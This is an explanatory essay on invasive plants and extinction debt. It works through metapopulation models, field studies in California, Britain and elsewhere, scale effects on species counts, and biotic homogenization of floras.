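Some native plants probably cannot survive the invasions that have already happened, but nobody knows how many. The ecologist David Richardson thinks recorded extinctions are rare because invasions "have not been around long enough" (Scientific American, *How Invasive Species (Slowly) Push Plants Toward Extinction*). Many invasions also began well after the plant was introduced. UC Davis' *Invasive plant time bombs* describes a study of more than 5,700 invasive plant species in nine regions, which found that an introduced plant can take decades or centuries to start spreading, in one case up to 177 years. Nearby native plants face serious competition only once it spreads.

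The extinction debt is the set of native species that are still present but will die out unless something intervenes. The relaxation time is the time from the damage to the last of these extinctions. If the relaxation time is long enough, an extinction debt is compatible with almost any lack of extinctions, so the idea is useful only if it also leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

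### From habitat loss to invasion

The term comes from *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), by the ecologist David Tilman and three colleagues. Their model of a patchy landscape uses the trade-off described earlier, in which the best competitors spread slowly. When people destroy part of the habitat, more seeds land where nothing can grow. This harms slow spreaders most, so the model's best competitor dies out first, and the next best follows if the destruction continues.

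The doomed species may still be the most abundant plant in the remaining fragments, and ecologists had often considered dominant species safe because of their abundance. Tilman and colleagues called the later extinctions a debt because they result from destruction that has already happened. Further habitat loss caused more extinctions when the habitat was already more fragmented.

A native plant that cannot grow beneath an invader loses habitat when a hillside is invaded, much as it would if the hillside were paved, so ecologists could apply the same reasoning to invasions. The comparison is imperfect because a few natives may survive among the invaders and shed some seed, and because invaders, unlike pavement, can retreat in a drought.

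### The habitat threshold

A simpler model by the ecologist Richard Levins shows how a species can be doomed while it still occupies many places. It treats the species as a metapopulation, a set of local populations linked by dispersal, in which empty sites can be recolonized. Let h be the share of all sites that the species could live in and p the share that it occupies:

dp/dt = cp(h − p) − ep

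Seeds from occupied sites found new populations at rate c, but only on usable, empty sites, which make up a share h − p of all sites. Existing local populations die out at rate e. When the species is rare, p is close to zero, so the species grows at rate ch − e, which is positive only if h exceeds e/c. If it does, the occupied share settles at h − e/c; otherwise, the species eventually disappears.

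Suppose c is 0.05 and e is 0.01 a year, so an average local population lasts a century. The native species needs more than 0.01/0.05 = 20 percent of the sites to be usable. Before the invasion, 60 percent are usable and the native species occupies 40 percent. Invaders then take three-quarters of the usable sites at random, leaving 15 percent of all sites usable. The native species had filled two-thirds of its habitat, so it now holds two-thirds of that 15 percent, or 10 percent of all sites.

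The invaders spread no further, but the native keeps declining because new populations no longer replace the ones that die out. It occupies about 5 percent of sites after 100 years and 1 percent after 500. In a landscape of 1,000 sites, the calculated number of occupied sites falls below one after about 1,400 years, although the last few populations would probably die out sooner by chance. Botanists who searched the whole landscape would keep finding the species for centuries.

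The table shows how the result depends on the habitat that the invaders leave:

| Usable sites after the invasion | Occupied at once | After 100 years | After 500 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 16.7 percent | 11.0 percent | 6.3 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 percent | 13.3 percent | 8.0 percent | 3.1 percent | None |
| 15 percent | 10.0 percent | 5.4 percent | 1.2 percent | None |
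| 5 percent | 3.3 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.06 percent | None |

A native left with 25 percent of the sites persists and one left with 20 percent does not, yet both lose more than a third of their populations in the first century. The decline is slowest for species that only just miss the threshold. *From habitat decline to collapse* (2024), which uses a spatially explicit model, likewise finds that decline near the threshold can be arbitrarily slow, so that a shrinking population appears stable over short periods. Species in this position are hard to recognize as doomed, but a small gain in habitat could save them. (Slow exclusion between near-equal competitors, described earlier, produces a similar delay within a single site.)

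Levins-type models treat each site as either occupied or empty and ignore the births and deaths within it (*Persistence/extinction scenarios in an almost periodic metapopulation with competition and habitat destruction*, 2024). The basic Levins model also assumes that all sites are equally good and that seed from one site is equally likely to reach any other.

In *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, Craig Loehle objected to how the 1994 model handled dispersal. He pointed out that destroyed sites in the model do harm by wasting seed, and that they waste much of it only if they are scattered among the surviving sites. He imagined a grid of 100 by 100 cells with a single block of 30 by 30 destroyed. This removes nine percent of the habitat, but only the 120 surviving cells bordering the block lose half their seed to it. The average loss of seed across the remaining habitat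 is 0.66 percent.

By this argument, an invader that covers one side of an island and leaves the other intact creates much less extinction debt than one that breaks the natives' habitat into small pieces. But Loehle also calculated that when people repeatedly kill plants in random patches, as in slash-and-burn farming, even more of the strong competitors are doomed than the original model predicted.

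### Islands of natives in a California grassland

Native plants in parts of California have the scattered distribution that makes an extinction debt more likely. Invaders dominate nearly all of the state's original 9.2 million hectares of grassland, and Seabloom and colleagues describe natives that survive mainly on hummocks, patches of serpentine soil. At Sedgwick Reserve, near Santa Barbara, native species outnumber invasive ones on the rocky hummocks but are outnumbered in the surrounding grassland, according to *Plant communities in harsh sites are less invaded*.

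Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, asked whether natives could persist in refuges of this kind. Local populations die out and re-establish too slowly for researchers to measure the rates directly, so Gilbert and Levine linked those rates to competition, seed production and dispersal, which can be measured in the field.

In one experiment at Sedgwick, researchers sowed several native species, including *Lasthenia californica*, a small annual flower. Some plots contained the invasive wild oat *Avena fatua*, and others contained purple needlegrass, a native bunchgrass. Live Science's *Survival Odds Grim for Native Plants Fighting Invaders* reported that seedlings generally did poorly among the exotic grasses and that no native flowers grew in one wild-oat plot.

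The team combined the field measurements with recent techniques for judging whether a metapopulation can persist. These techniques extend the Levins model to a real map. Each refuge has its own risk of losing its population, which is higher for small refuges, and its own chance of receiving seed from each of the others, which falls with distance. Researchers then calculate whether recolonization across the whole network can keep pace with local extinction.

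Gilbert and Levine concluded that the grasses had made native metapopulations much less likely to persist, both by shrinking the refuges and by leaving the natives with poor ground. Smaller populations produce less seed and die out more often. In an earlier abstract, *Transforming Landscapes* (2010), the same researchers estimated that the best habitat yields up to three times as much seed as the worst, and the grasses have invaded the best habitat most heavily.

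The grasses had also made it harder for seed to travel between refuges. Native plants once grew on the ground between the hummocks. These populations could not sustain themselves, but some of their seed reached other hummocks. Gilbert and Levine estimated that the decline of these populations had cut colonization rates by up to 90 percent for some species.

In the Levins example, a reduction of that size matters more than any plausible loss of sites. It would lower c from 0.05 to 0.005 and raise the threshold from 20 percent of the sites to 200 percent, which is impossible, so the native would eventually die out even if the invaders had taken none of its sites.

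The 2013 study found that the extinctions it predicted could take hundreds of years. Mediterranean grasses arrived in California with Spanish settlers from the late eighteenth century, so many of these extinctions would not have happened yet. The forecast assumes that rates estimated from short experiments will hold for centuries, and that the model correctly converts seed counts into chances of local extinction.

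The study also concerns only one landscape, Sedgwick. *Lasthenia californica* grows across much of California, so its loss from Sedgwick would be a local extinction. The University of Toronto overstated the result in its press release, *Invading species can extinguish native plants*, when it wrote that invaders "will likely eliminate native plants growing in the wild".

A longer study of the same type of habitat is somewhat more encouraging. In *Spatial refugia, invasion, and climate change*, Hallett, Farrer and colleagues (2015) analysed 31 years of plant records from California serpentine outcrops. The exotic grass *Bromus hordeaceus* invaded and receded several times, and population models suggested that periodic dry spells had kept it from persisting. The numbers of native plants depended mainly on crowding by their own species and on local disturbance. A short experiment run while the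 grass was abundant could therefore exaggerate the threat, although these records do not show whether enough seed still moves between outcrops.

The refuges can also fail. Hallett and colleagues cite earlier findings that nitrogen from human activity had fertilized serpentine refuges and turned them into communities of non-native plants. In a Hawaiian dry forest, resource-poor habitats did not protect the natives. *Invasion and native species loss through local extinction* reports that invaders in this forest spread fastest in the more favourable habitats but significantly increased native losses only in those with fewer resources. The perennial grass *Pennisetum setaceum* was the invader most closely associated with these losses.

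### Seeds and seedlings as warning signs

Ecologists haven't done metapopulation calculations for most invaded landscapes, so they look for signs that native plants are failing to replace themselves. Downey and Richardson count two findings mentioned earlier as signs of extinction debt: the shrunken native seed banks under *Acacia saligna* in South Africa and the lower seed output of herbs under the honeysuckle *Lonicera maackii* in the United States.

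In the oldest South African acacia stands, whole groups of native plants had disappeared above ground, including shrubs of the protea family that hold their seeds on the plant until a fire. Bracken and the shrub *Searsia lucida* survived even there. In Australia, soil under the invasive grass *Stenotaphrum secundatum* contained seeds of fewer native species, and the seed bank had become less like the plants growing above it. Native tree seedlings fell below one per two square metres once the American honeysuckle covered more than about 15 percent of the ground.

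Low seed output alone does not prove that a native plant is doomed. Suppose 90 percent of a herb's plants survive each year and new plants add another 25 percent, so the population can grow by 15 percent a year when it has room. If an invader halves the seed crop and the number of new plants falls by half too, the population can still grow by 2.5 percent a year. A second herb has the same survival rate, but new plants add only 15 percent. Halving its seed crop turns growth of 5 percent into a decline of 2.5 percent, so only the second herb is committed to extinction, even though both lost the same share of their seeds.

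To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to measure seed production, deaths, and the movement of seed into and out of a population. In 2016, Downey and Richardson knew of no study that had examined an invader's effect on all of these for any single native species. The signs from South Africa, Australia and the United States are therefore good reasons to suspect an extinction debt, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

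### Evidence from older losses of habitat

Old maps and photographs record the loss of habitat to farming better than botanists have recorded most invasions. Researchers can use them to test whether species are already committed to extinction, without relying on a forecast. If the number of species in a habitat fragment fits the fragment's former size better than its present size, the fragment probably holds more species than it can keep.

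Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues (2010), in *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, applied this test to 147 grasslands in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden. They compared recent aerial photographs with ones taken mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, then counted plants and butterflies that specialize in grassland. On a scale from 0 to 1, the past area of a grassland scored 0.97 as a predictor of its plant species today, while its present area scored 0.54. For butterflies, present area scored almost 1 and past area 0.31. The butterflies' delayed extinctions seem to have finished within about forty years, while those of the plants, most of which live much longer, have not.

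The result is less secure than these scores suggest, because a separate analysis of each country found only a weak sign of a plant debt in Germany and none elsewhere. Wetlands near Zürich may also have a plant debt. Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants*, surveyed 55 wetlands in a region that had lost 90 percent of its wetland in 150 years. They used the 27 sites that had kept most of their area to calculate how many species a wetland of a given size should hold. The other 28 had shrunk to an average of 18 percent of their former area, and they held more species of long-lived specialist plants than predicted. Mosses and their relatives showed no such surplus.

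Both studies make it plausible that extinction debts in long-lived plants can last for decades, and the results from the Zürich wetlands suggest they can last more than a century. Neither study shows that invaders create debts of the same size. Many of the natives at Sedgwick are annuals, so long-lived adults cannot explain much of the predicted delay in extinction there. That delay comes mainly from the slow turnover of whole populations.

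### Fast losses first, or slow ones?

Recent theory suggests that species can be lost at very different speeds. Halley and Pimm (2023) note in *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* that forest fragments of 1 to 100 square kilometres lost half their species within decades. Areas of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, isolated by rising seas at the end of the last ice age, took on the order of 10,000 years to lose half. The difference may be due partly to size and partly to timing, because the most vulnerable species die out first, leaving hardier ones.

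Halley and Pimm simulated a community in which species differ in abundance and good and bad years come at random. In one version, based on birds in forest fragments near Manaus in Brazil, habitat disappeared suddenly. Many species died out soon afterwards, and the rest followed much more slowly. In the other, based on Britain's wild birds, every species' population shrank by about 15 percent a decade. Few species died out at first, but the rate of extinction then rose exponentially. They warn that the early losses in such a decline could be too few to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

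*Extinction drives emergent metastability in complex ecosystems*, a theoretical study from August 2026, describes an even longer tail of extinction times. In its model, the rarest species all last about the same short time, whatever their exact numbers. Among more common species, expected survival time grows roughly with the exponential of the square of abundance, so a species that is twice as common can last thousands of times longer.

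An invader that isolates a refuge within a few years resembles the Brazilian case. Many of the losses should then come early, so if no natives die out in the following decades, that is some evidence against a large extinction debt. An invader that spreads across an island over a century, as miconia has been doing on Tahiti, is closer to the British case, and a lack of early extinctions is then only weak evidence. Where extinctions would take many thousands of years, people have plenty of time to act, and the climate and the invader will probably change before then anyway.

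### The case against a large debt

Sceptics suspect that ecologists sometimes use extinction debt to excuse failed predictions. Large areas hold more species than small ones, and many forecasts estimate extinctions by reading that relationship backwards, from a large area to a smaller one. *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) points out that such forecasts almost always exceed observed extinctions, and that the idea of an extinction debt arose from this discrepancy. The paper instead attributes the discrepancy to a flaw in the method.

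This is a fair criticism of any debt calculated by subtracting observed losses from forecast ones. It does not apply to the Sedgwick calculation, which started from how plants performed in the field. But it does mean the gap between the thousands of naturalized plants and the handful of recorded extinctions is not itself evidence of a debt.

The fossil record gives sceptics a stronger argument. Large numbers of species have invaded new regions before, for example when falling seas joined two land masses. Catford and colleagues acknowledge that these prehistoric invasions caused few, if any, extinctions through competition. Those invasions had far longer than a few centuries to cause extinctions, so a short record cannot explain why so few occurred. However, the plants most at risk today are confined to one ridge or one small island, and such plants rarely leave fossils. Modern invaders also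 arrive faster, often in places where people have already broken up the native plants' habitat.

### How much does a century without losses prove?

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same evidence is under two hypotheses. Suppose an invader has dominated a landscape for 100 years and one native plant is still there. If the native can persist, the probability of finding it is close to 1. If it is doomed, with a constant risk of extinction and an average survival time of 500 years, the probability that it survives the first century is e^(−100/500), or 0.82. The ratio is 1/0.82, about 1.2. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability that the native can persist at 55 percent.

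Records of many species can be more informative. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favour of persistence if none of the natives dies out in the first century and their fates are independent:

| What a debt would mean for each native | 1 native | 10 natives | 50 natives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, average survival of 500 years | 1.2 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| Constant risk, average survival of 2,000 years | 1.05 | 1.6 | 12 |
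| No chance of dying out in the first two centuries | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 22,000 shows that a short record can rule out a fast extinction debt affecting many species. But a constant extinction risk poorly describes a native that still has many populations, because it has to lose nearly all of them before it can die out. In the Levins example, a doomed native still occupies 54 of 1,000 sites after a century, so it is almost certain to survive that long. Weather and fire also affect many species at once, so fifty natives provide less evidence than fifty independent cases would.

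If alien plants had doomed 200 of New Zealand's roughly 2,000 native plant species 150 years ago, and each doomed species faced a constant risk of extinction and survived for 500 years on average, about 52 should have died out by now. The Red List includes only six extinct plants from the country, whatever the cause. A debt of 20 species would have produced about five extinctions. A large and fast debt looks very unlikely in New Zealand, but a small one, or a large one whose losses come late, remains possible.

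### What would refute a predicted debt

Counting populations can test for an extinction debt sooner than counting species can. If botanists visited all 1,000 sites in the Levins example a century after the invasion and again 20 years later, they should find that the native had died out at about ten sites and colonized about five new ones. If the native were persisting at a steady level, gains and losses would roughly match. A prediction of debt would be wrong if surveys in many landscapes kept finding that new populations replaced the lost ones.

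Data from one landscape would rarely show whether a native plant is committed to extinction, since a plant with a steady population could easily lose ten sites and gain five by chance. Botanists would also have to check the soil for seeds at sites that seem empty, because a population that lies dormant as seed and then regrows can look like a loss followed by a recolonization.

A researcher could also run the earlier test on a rare native through both wet and dry years. If the native increases on average among established invaders, it can still live on invaded ground, and a calculation that treats such ground as unusable overestimates the debt. Another test would compare old and recent invasions of similar density. If natives are dying out after a delay, they should be missing from more of the older invasions, after allowing for differences in soil and grazing. Researchers can confirm a debt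 by returning to see whether losses continue. *Unprecedented plant species loss after a decade in fragmented subtropical Chaco Serrano* reports continuing losses in South American forest, although habitat fragmentation caused them.

### How a debt can be cancelled

A native plant committed to extinction can still be saved if conditions improve before its last population dies. In the Levins example, people could clear invaders a century after the invasion and raise the usable share of sites from 15 to 25 percent. The native, which occupies 5.4 percent of sites by then, would settle at 5 percent instead of disappearing. A botanist would see almost no change at first, because the clearing prevents later losses.

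Better dispersal could achieve the same result without clearing much land. With 15 percent of sites usable, the native persists if c rises by about a third, from 0.05 to just above 0.067. People can carry seed to empty refuges or create new refuges between existing ones. Gilbert suggested adding habitat that is too poor for the invaders and would form "bridges" between native patches, according to the University of Toronto. This may be safer than spraying, since Live Science notes that pesticides sometimes do more harm than good.

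Natives and invaders may also change by themselves. Natives that tolerate shade or crowding leave more offspring, so a large and varied enough population can evolve to survive better among invaders. Pests and diseases may eventually start to harm an invader. Downey and Richardson acknowledge studies in which the effects of an invasion weakened over time, but invaders can also become more competitive, as Canadian horseweed seems to have done.

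In Sweden, plants from old grasslands have lasted long enough to make restoration promising. *Vegetation in clear-cuts depends on previous land use* found that about a century after grassland became forest, clear-cuts there still had a better grassland flora than clear-cuts with a longer history as forest. It recommends bringing back grazing animals and enlarging and reconnecting the grasslands, because protecting the remaining fragments would not be enough to prevent further losses.

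Successful management makes a forecast of extinction harder to judge. If rangers clear an invasive plant and the native species survives, the clearing may have saved it, or it may never have been in danger. The rangers could find out by leaving some comparable sites uncleared, but few would risk that with the last populations of a rare plant.

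## Why do invaded plots lose species while regions gain them?

An invasion can lower the number of species in every plot it reaches while the number in the whole region rises, as it has on many islands. A native species lost from the plots still counts toward the region's total if it survives elsewhere in the region, and the alien species adds one. Whether losses in plots lead to losses in regions depends partly on how quickly the difference in species count between invaded and uninvaded ground shrinks as the surveyed area grows.

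### A loss that shrinks with area

In *Invasive plants have scale-dependent effects on diversity by altering species-area relationships* (2013), Powell, Chase and Knight measured this gap in three kinds of American forest, each with a different dominant invader: the fire tree (*Morella faya*) in Hawaii, the shrub Amur honeysuckle (*Lonicera maackii*) in Missouri, and the mat-forming herb cerulean flax lily (*Dianella ensifolia*) in Florida. At ten sites, they paired a plot where the invader covered more than 90 percent of the ground with a plot just beyond the invasion front. In each plot they counted the understory species in nested areas of 1, 5, 25, 100 and 500 square metres.

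At all ten sites, the invaded plot had fewer species in the smallest area but gained species faster as the area grew. The proportional loss was therefore much smaller at 500 square metres than at one. It shrank further when the team combined each invader's plots into areas of 1,500 to 2,000 square metres.

Ecologists describe how the number of species rises with area using the formula S = cA^z. Here S is the number of species, A is the area, c is the number of species in one unit of area, and z sets how fast the number rises. Suppose uninvaded land has c = 20 and z = 0.15, while invaded land has c = 12 and z = 0.25:

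| Units of area | Species on uninvaded land | Species on invaded land | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 40 percent fewer |
| 10 | 28.3 | 21.3 | 24 percent fewer |
| 100 | 39.9 | 37.9 | 5 percent fewer |
| 1,000 | 56.4 | 67.5 | 20 percent more |

Surveys of the same land can accurately show a severe loss of species in a single plot but very little loss across a hundred plots.

The last row shows why the formula can't be extended indefinitely. Its two curves cross at about 165 units, after which it predicts more species on invaded land than on uninvaded land. The formula doesn't account for the limited number of species in a real flora. Tiffany Knight, one of the researchers, explains in WashU's *Global plant diversity still hinges on local battles against invasives, study suggests* that the number of species levels off as people search more ground, and that it levels off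 later on invaded land. The curves should then meet, unless the invader has eliminated some species from the whole area.

Even 2,000 square metres is only a fifth of a hectare, so the field results show that the loss shrinks over small distances but not what happens across an island.

### Common plants, rare plants

Invaded plots lose species mainly because they contain far fewer plants. *The Effects of Invasive Plants on Biodiversity Across Spatial Scales* (Powell 2013), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that invaded plots had 65 to 91 percent fewer plants, not counting the invader. At one Missouri site, fifty one-metre squares held 4,378 plants on the uninvaded side and 374 on the invaded side. With so few plants in each square, many species are missing by chance, even if they grow a few metres away. Ecologists call this a sampling effect.

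Imagine a site of 500 square metres with 10 common native species, each with 1,000 plants, and 20 rare ones, each with 20 plants. The plants are scattered at random. An invader then kills 90 percent of the common plants and some share of the rare ones:

| Share of rare plants killed | Average species in one square metre | Species on the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the invasion) | 9.4 | 30 |
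| 50 percent | 2.2 | 30 |
| 90 percent | 1.9 | 28 |
| 99 percent | 1.8 | 14 |

In all three invasions, the average square metre loses about four-fifths of its species, but the whole site may lose none or more than half. Species counts in small plots mostly reflect what happens to common plants, while the count for the whole site depends on the rare ones.

In the field study, the common species lost a larger share of their plants than the rare ones, and the relationship was statistically significant at eight of the ten sites. Part of this pattern would probably appear even between two uninvaded plots, because a species that is unusually abundant in one plot will often be less abundant in the next. But Powell also followed seven native herbs in Missouri forests with and without Amur honeysuckle. The honeysuckle reduced the population growth of all seven, and it did so more for the common species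 than for the rare ones. Most of the rare species still had stable or growing populations under it.

Shade seems to explain the difference. Less light reached the forest floor under the honeysuckle, and when Powell grew the species in deep shade in a greenhouse, the common ones lost more weight than the rare ones. Another invader, such as one that changes the soil, could favour different natives.

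Some species were missing from the invaded sites. When Powell simulated removing the same number of plants at random, the simulated sites kept more species than the real ones. So the rare species had fared better than the common ones but were still at risk.

"Rare" in this study means having few plants at a site, which is different from growing in few places. A herb with ten plants in one Missouri wood may grow in thousands of other woods, whereas the species that *Miconia* probably threatens on Tahiti grow nowhere else. Powell modeled this difference with 150 native species spread over 100 patches of habitat. An invader reached 90 patches and eliminated about 40 percent of the native species in each. When most natives occupied many patches, hardly any disappeared from the region. When many occupied only a few patches and the invader harmed those species most, the region lost a larger share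 of its species than the average patch did. Powell considers this combination rather unlikely in general, but it could occur on an island with many endemic plants.

### How typical are the worst plots?

Powell and her colleagues combined 125 comparisons from 57 studies in a 2011 meta-analysis and also found smaller species losses in larger plots, but plot size explained only about 10 percent of the variation. Of the 125 comparisons, 99 used plots of 25 square metres or less. Invaders that covered more of the ground tended to cause greater losses.

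*Giant invasive Heracleum persicum*, a study of a large hogweed, found that invaded plots had on average two fewer native species than uninvaded ones. Of the 54 common native species, 47 covered less ground in the invaded plots. Most of the harm was a loss of abundance, which a species count doesn't measure.

In *A plea for scale, and why it matters for invasive species management*, McMillan and colleagues (2023) studied a much wider range of areas. They surveyed eight grasslands of 333 to 809 hectares containing *Lespedeza cuneata*, an invasive legume. Where the legume was more abundant, plant diversity was lower in areas of 0.1 square metres but unchanged or higher in areas above 3 million square metres. Varied landscapes may suit both the legume and native plants, so the higher diversity does not mean that the legume helped native plants. The team also warns that a denser invasion could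 be more harmful, although earlier research suggests that the legume may not exceed 20 percent cover across large landscapes.

Stohlgren and Rejmánek (2014), in *No universal scale-dependent impacts of invasive species on native plant species richness*, objected that Powell's team had compared only the extremes of invasion. They analysed 706 plots from forests, grasslands and deserts, and another 316 from forests, all chosen without regard to how heavily they were invaded. More than 70 percent of the plots had no alien plants, and fewer than 1 percent had over 90 percent alien cover. In the set of 706, species accumulated slightly more slowly with area where alien cover was higher, the opposite of Powell's result. In the set of 316, they accumulated faster where aliens made up a larger share of the cover.

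Stohlgren and Rejmánek's results are a good reason not to treat the ten paired sites as typical of American vegetation. But they are a poor test of the effects of a dense invader, because at most seven plots in the first set and three in the second were that heavily invaded. Stohlgren and Rejmánek also counted native and alien species together, so new aliens could offset losses of natives. They accept that comparisons like Powell's may show the worst case, which matters most for a native whose whole range an invader could cover.

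### How much cover does it take?

Some invaders seem to do little damage until they become dense. Downey and Richardson collected studies that looked for a level of cover above which native plants declined:

| Invader and country | What declined | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Lantana camara*, Australia | Fern species | 30 percent cover |
| *Lantana camara*, Australia | Herb and vine species | Below 80 percent cover |
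| *Lantana camara*, Australia | Tree and shrub species | None found |
| *Tradescantia fluminensis*, New Zealand | Number and abundance of native species | 0.75 cubic metres of the plant in a plot of 4 square metres |
| *Pereskia aculeata*, South Africa | Number of native species | Below 50 percent density |
| *Lonicera maackii*, United States | Cover of native herbs | 20 percent cover |
| *Lonicera maackii*, United States | Number of native tree species among seedlings | 50 percent cover |

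*Lantana* is a thicket-forming shrub, and *Tradescantia* is a creeping herb that forms a mat. The *Tradescantia* threshold is equivalent to a mat about 19 centimetres deep across the whole plot. Beyond it, native species in all groups declined abruptly and to a similar degree. Under *Lantana*, ferns declined long before most herbs and vines. Trees and shrubs showed no threshold, perhaps because their adults live a long time.

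Thresholds help explain why a region can keep its species despite an invader that is common there. If *Lantana* covered 20 percent of every hectare evenly, even the ferns might persist throughout. If it covered a fifth of the hectares completely and left the rest clear, the ferns could disappear from that fifth and survive elsewhere. The regional average would be 20 percent in both cases, so it could not show which plots were losing species. Managers may also be able to protect some natives by thinning an invader they cannot eradicate.

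### Following one site through time

The 26-year resurvey under the vine *Clematis vitalba* in New Zealand compared a site with its own past, which avoids one weakness of paired plots. It also tracked named species. Downey and Richardson criticize invasion studies for relying on simple species counts, which can stay level while new species replace lost ones.

Surveyors could not find 24 percent of the native species again, but the vine did not necessarily cause all of these losses. Small populations appear and disappear even without an invader. If 1 percent of the species disappeared from the site each year for reasons unrelated to the vine and did not return, 23 percent would be missing after 26 years. The rate of such losses may be much lower, in which case the vine probably caused most of the disappearances. Surveys of similar uninvaded sites over the same years would show how much of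 the loss to attribute to the vine.

### The dispute over British plants

Britain has a repeated national survey of this kind, the Countryside Survey, which records plants in sample one-kilometre squares across England, Wales and Scotland. Thomas and Palmer (2015), in *Non-native plants add to the British flora without negative consequences*, compared records from the 479 squares surveyed in both 1990 and 2007 to test whether invasive plants will exclude natives if given enough time.

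Thomas and Palmer reasoned that if alien plants threatened the diversity of Britain's flora, aliens should still be increasing relative to natives, and native species should be declining where the number of alien species was rising. But changes in cover and in the number of occupied squares did not differ significantly between native and alien plants, and squares that gained more alien species also tended to gain more native ones. The 50 most widespread plants were all native. Thomas and Palmer concluded that alien plants do not pose this threat, and that farming, nitrogen pollution and climate explain more of the changes in Britain's vegetation.

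Hulme, Pauchard and colleagues (2015), in *Challenging the view that invasive non-native plants are not a significant threat*, replied that the survey could not support such a broad conclusion. It shows large-scale changes in common habitats, but its sites are a random sample of types of countryside, so it is poor at detecting the effects of invaders that dominate particular places. They also objected that conservation scientists had never believed every alien species was a threat.

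The details of the survey support this objection. Surveyors recorded plants in about five 200-square-metre plots per square on average, or roughly 0.1 percent of its area. Only 81 of Britain's 1,728 alien plant species appeared in the plots in both years. *Interactions between non-native plant species and the floristic composition of common habitats* (Maskell and colleagues, 2006) had already found that notorious invaders such as Japanese knotweed, Himalayan balsam and *Rhododendron ponticum* were uncommon in the survey's 1998 plots. Thomas and Palmer reasonably take the scarcity of most aliens as evidence that they have little effect nationally, but a rare native could disappear from a riverbank covered in balsam without changing any of the survey's results.

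The comparison of cover is also less decisive than it looks. Among the species that increased, natives together gained 9.6 times as much cover as aliens. But natives outnumbered aliens eight to one in this part of the analysis, so the average native and the average alien gained similar amounts. Only eight of the aliens had arrived since 1500. Their median gain in cover was 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for the natives. With so few species, this difference could easily be due to chance, but a real difference could also go undetected. Five of the eight were crops or timber trees that people plant, so only three species show how recent arrivals spread on their own.

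The link between gains in native and alien species is better evidence, since it covers all 479 squares, but it explained only 14 percent of the variation. The two gains may also share a cause. If a farmer stops spraying a field, it can gain both native and alien weeds, and a surveyor who searches more carefully will find more of both. Neither possibility suggests that aliens were wiping out natives on a large scale in ordinary countryside, and 17 years was long enough for a strong effect to show.

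The survey does not rule out an extinction debt, however. Thomas and Palmer assumed that invaders would have to keep spreading to cause later extinctions, but in the Levins example the native species kept declining for centuries after the spread had stopped. Britain is also a favourable place to look for coexistence, because its plants recolonized northern Europe after the last ice age and the flora may still have room for more species. Thomas and Palmer say that isolated floras with many endemic plants need separate study.

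### What a pair of plots cannot prove

A comparison of paired plots assumes that the invaded plot was like the uninvaded one before the invader came. Suppose the uninvaded plot now has 20 native species and the invaded one has 12. The same counts could reflect different losses, depending on how many species the invaded plot started with. If both plots started with 20, the invaded plot has lost 40 percent. If it started with only 16, perhaps because cattle had grazed it, it has lost 25 percent since the invasion. If it had richer soil and started with 24, it has lost 50 percent.

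Powell's team reduced this problem by matching soil, slope and the main native trees, and by working at advancing invasion fronts. The "uninvaded" plots already contained small numbers of the invader, with plants of every size, so the ground clearly suited it and it would probably have taken over later. In most studies, the plots are more likely to be mismatched. Of the 125 comparisons in the 2011 meta-analysis, only six tracked the same plots before and after an invasion, and 15 came from experiments that added or removed an invader.

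Weeding out the invader can show whether it is still suppressing natives, which even a perfectly matched pair of plots cannot. The test is more informative if researchers also sow native seed in some cleared and some uncleared plots. If natives return only where researchers both clear the invader and sow seed, the invader was suppressing them and their local seed supply had also run out. If they don't return even there, the invader may have left lasting changes in the soil, or something else may have made the ground unsuitable.

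## What does a rising species count hide?

A species count doesn't show which species grow in a place, how many plants of each remain, or whether they grow anywhere else. The number of recorded plant species has roughly doubled on many islands, partly because people carried many of the same species to all of them. Ecologists call the growing similarity between the species lists of different places biotic homogenization. An island's count can rise while its flora becomes less distinctive, and even while the world loses species.

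### Two islands grow alike

Ecologists usually measure similarity on a scale from 0, for two places with no species in common, to 1, for identical lists. Let a be the number of species that both places have, b the number found only in the first and c the number found only in the second. Two common indices are:

Jaccard = a / (a + b + c)

Sørensen = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The Jaccard index is the fraction of all the species on the two lists that appear on both. The Sørensen index gives shared species double weight, so it is higher than the Jaccard index whenever the lists partly overlap.

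Imagine two islands with 100 native plant species each, all of them endemic to their own island. People bring the same 100 alien species to both, and all of these naturalize. Later, each island loses 10 of its endemics:

| Stage | Species on each island | Species on both islands together | Jaccard | Sørensen | Species lost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aliens | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
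| After both gain the same 100 aliens | 200 | 300 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After each loses 10 endemics | 190 | 280 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 20 |

Each island ends with 90 percent more species than it started with. The alien plants already grew elsewhere, so they added nothing to the world's total, which has fallen by 20 species.

Similarity is a poor guide to how many species have died out, because arrivals change the indices far more than extinctions do. The shared aliens raised the Jaccard index by 0.33, while the loss of 20 species raised it by only 0.02. Without aliens, the index would have stayed at 0 however many endemics died out. An extinction can also make two islands less alike, if a species that grew on both disappears from one.

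Alien plants can also make places less alike, which ecologists call differentiation. If two islands have 100 native species each and share 50 of them, their Jaccard index is 50/150, or 0.33. If each island then gains 100 alien species that the other lacks, the index falls to 50/350, or 0.14.

### How similar have the world's floras become?

Homogenization is much more common than differentiation among large regions. Yang, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *The global loss of floristic uniqueness*, compared lists of flowering plants for 658 countries, states, provinces and islands. They calculated the similarity of the native floras for all 216,153 possible pairs, then recalculated it with naturalized plants included. Similarity rose in 90.7 percent of pairs, and the median increase was 206 percent, roughly a tripling. Many pairs had very little in common to begin with, so a few shared naturalized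 plants could produce a large percentage increase.

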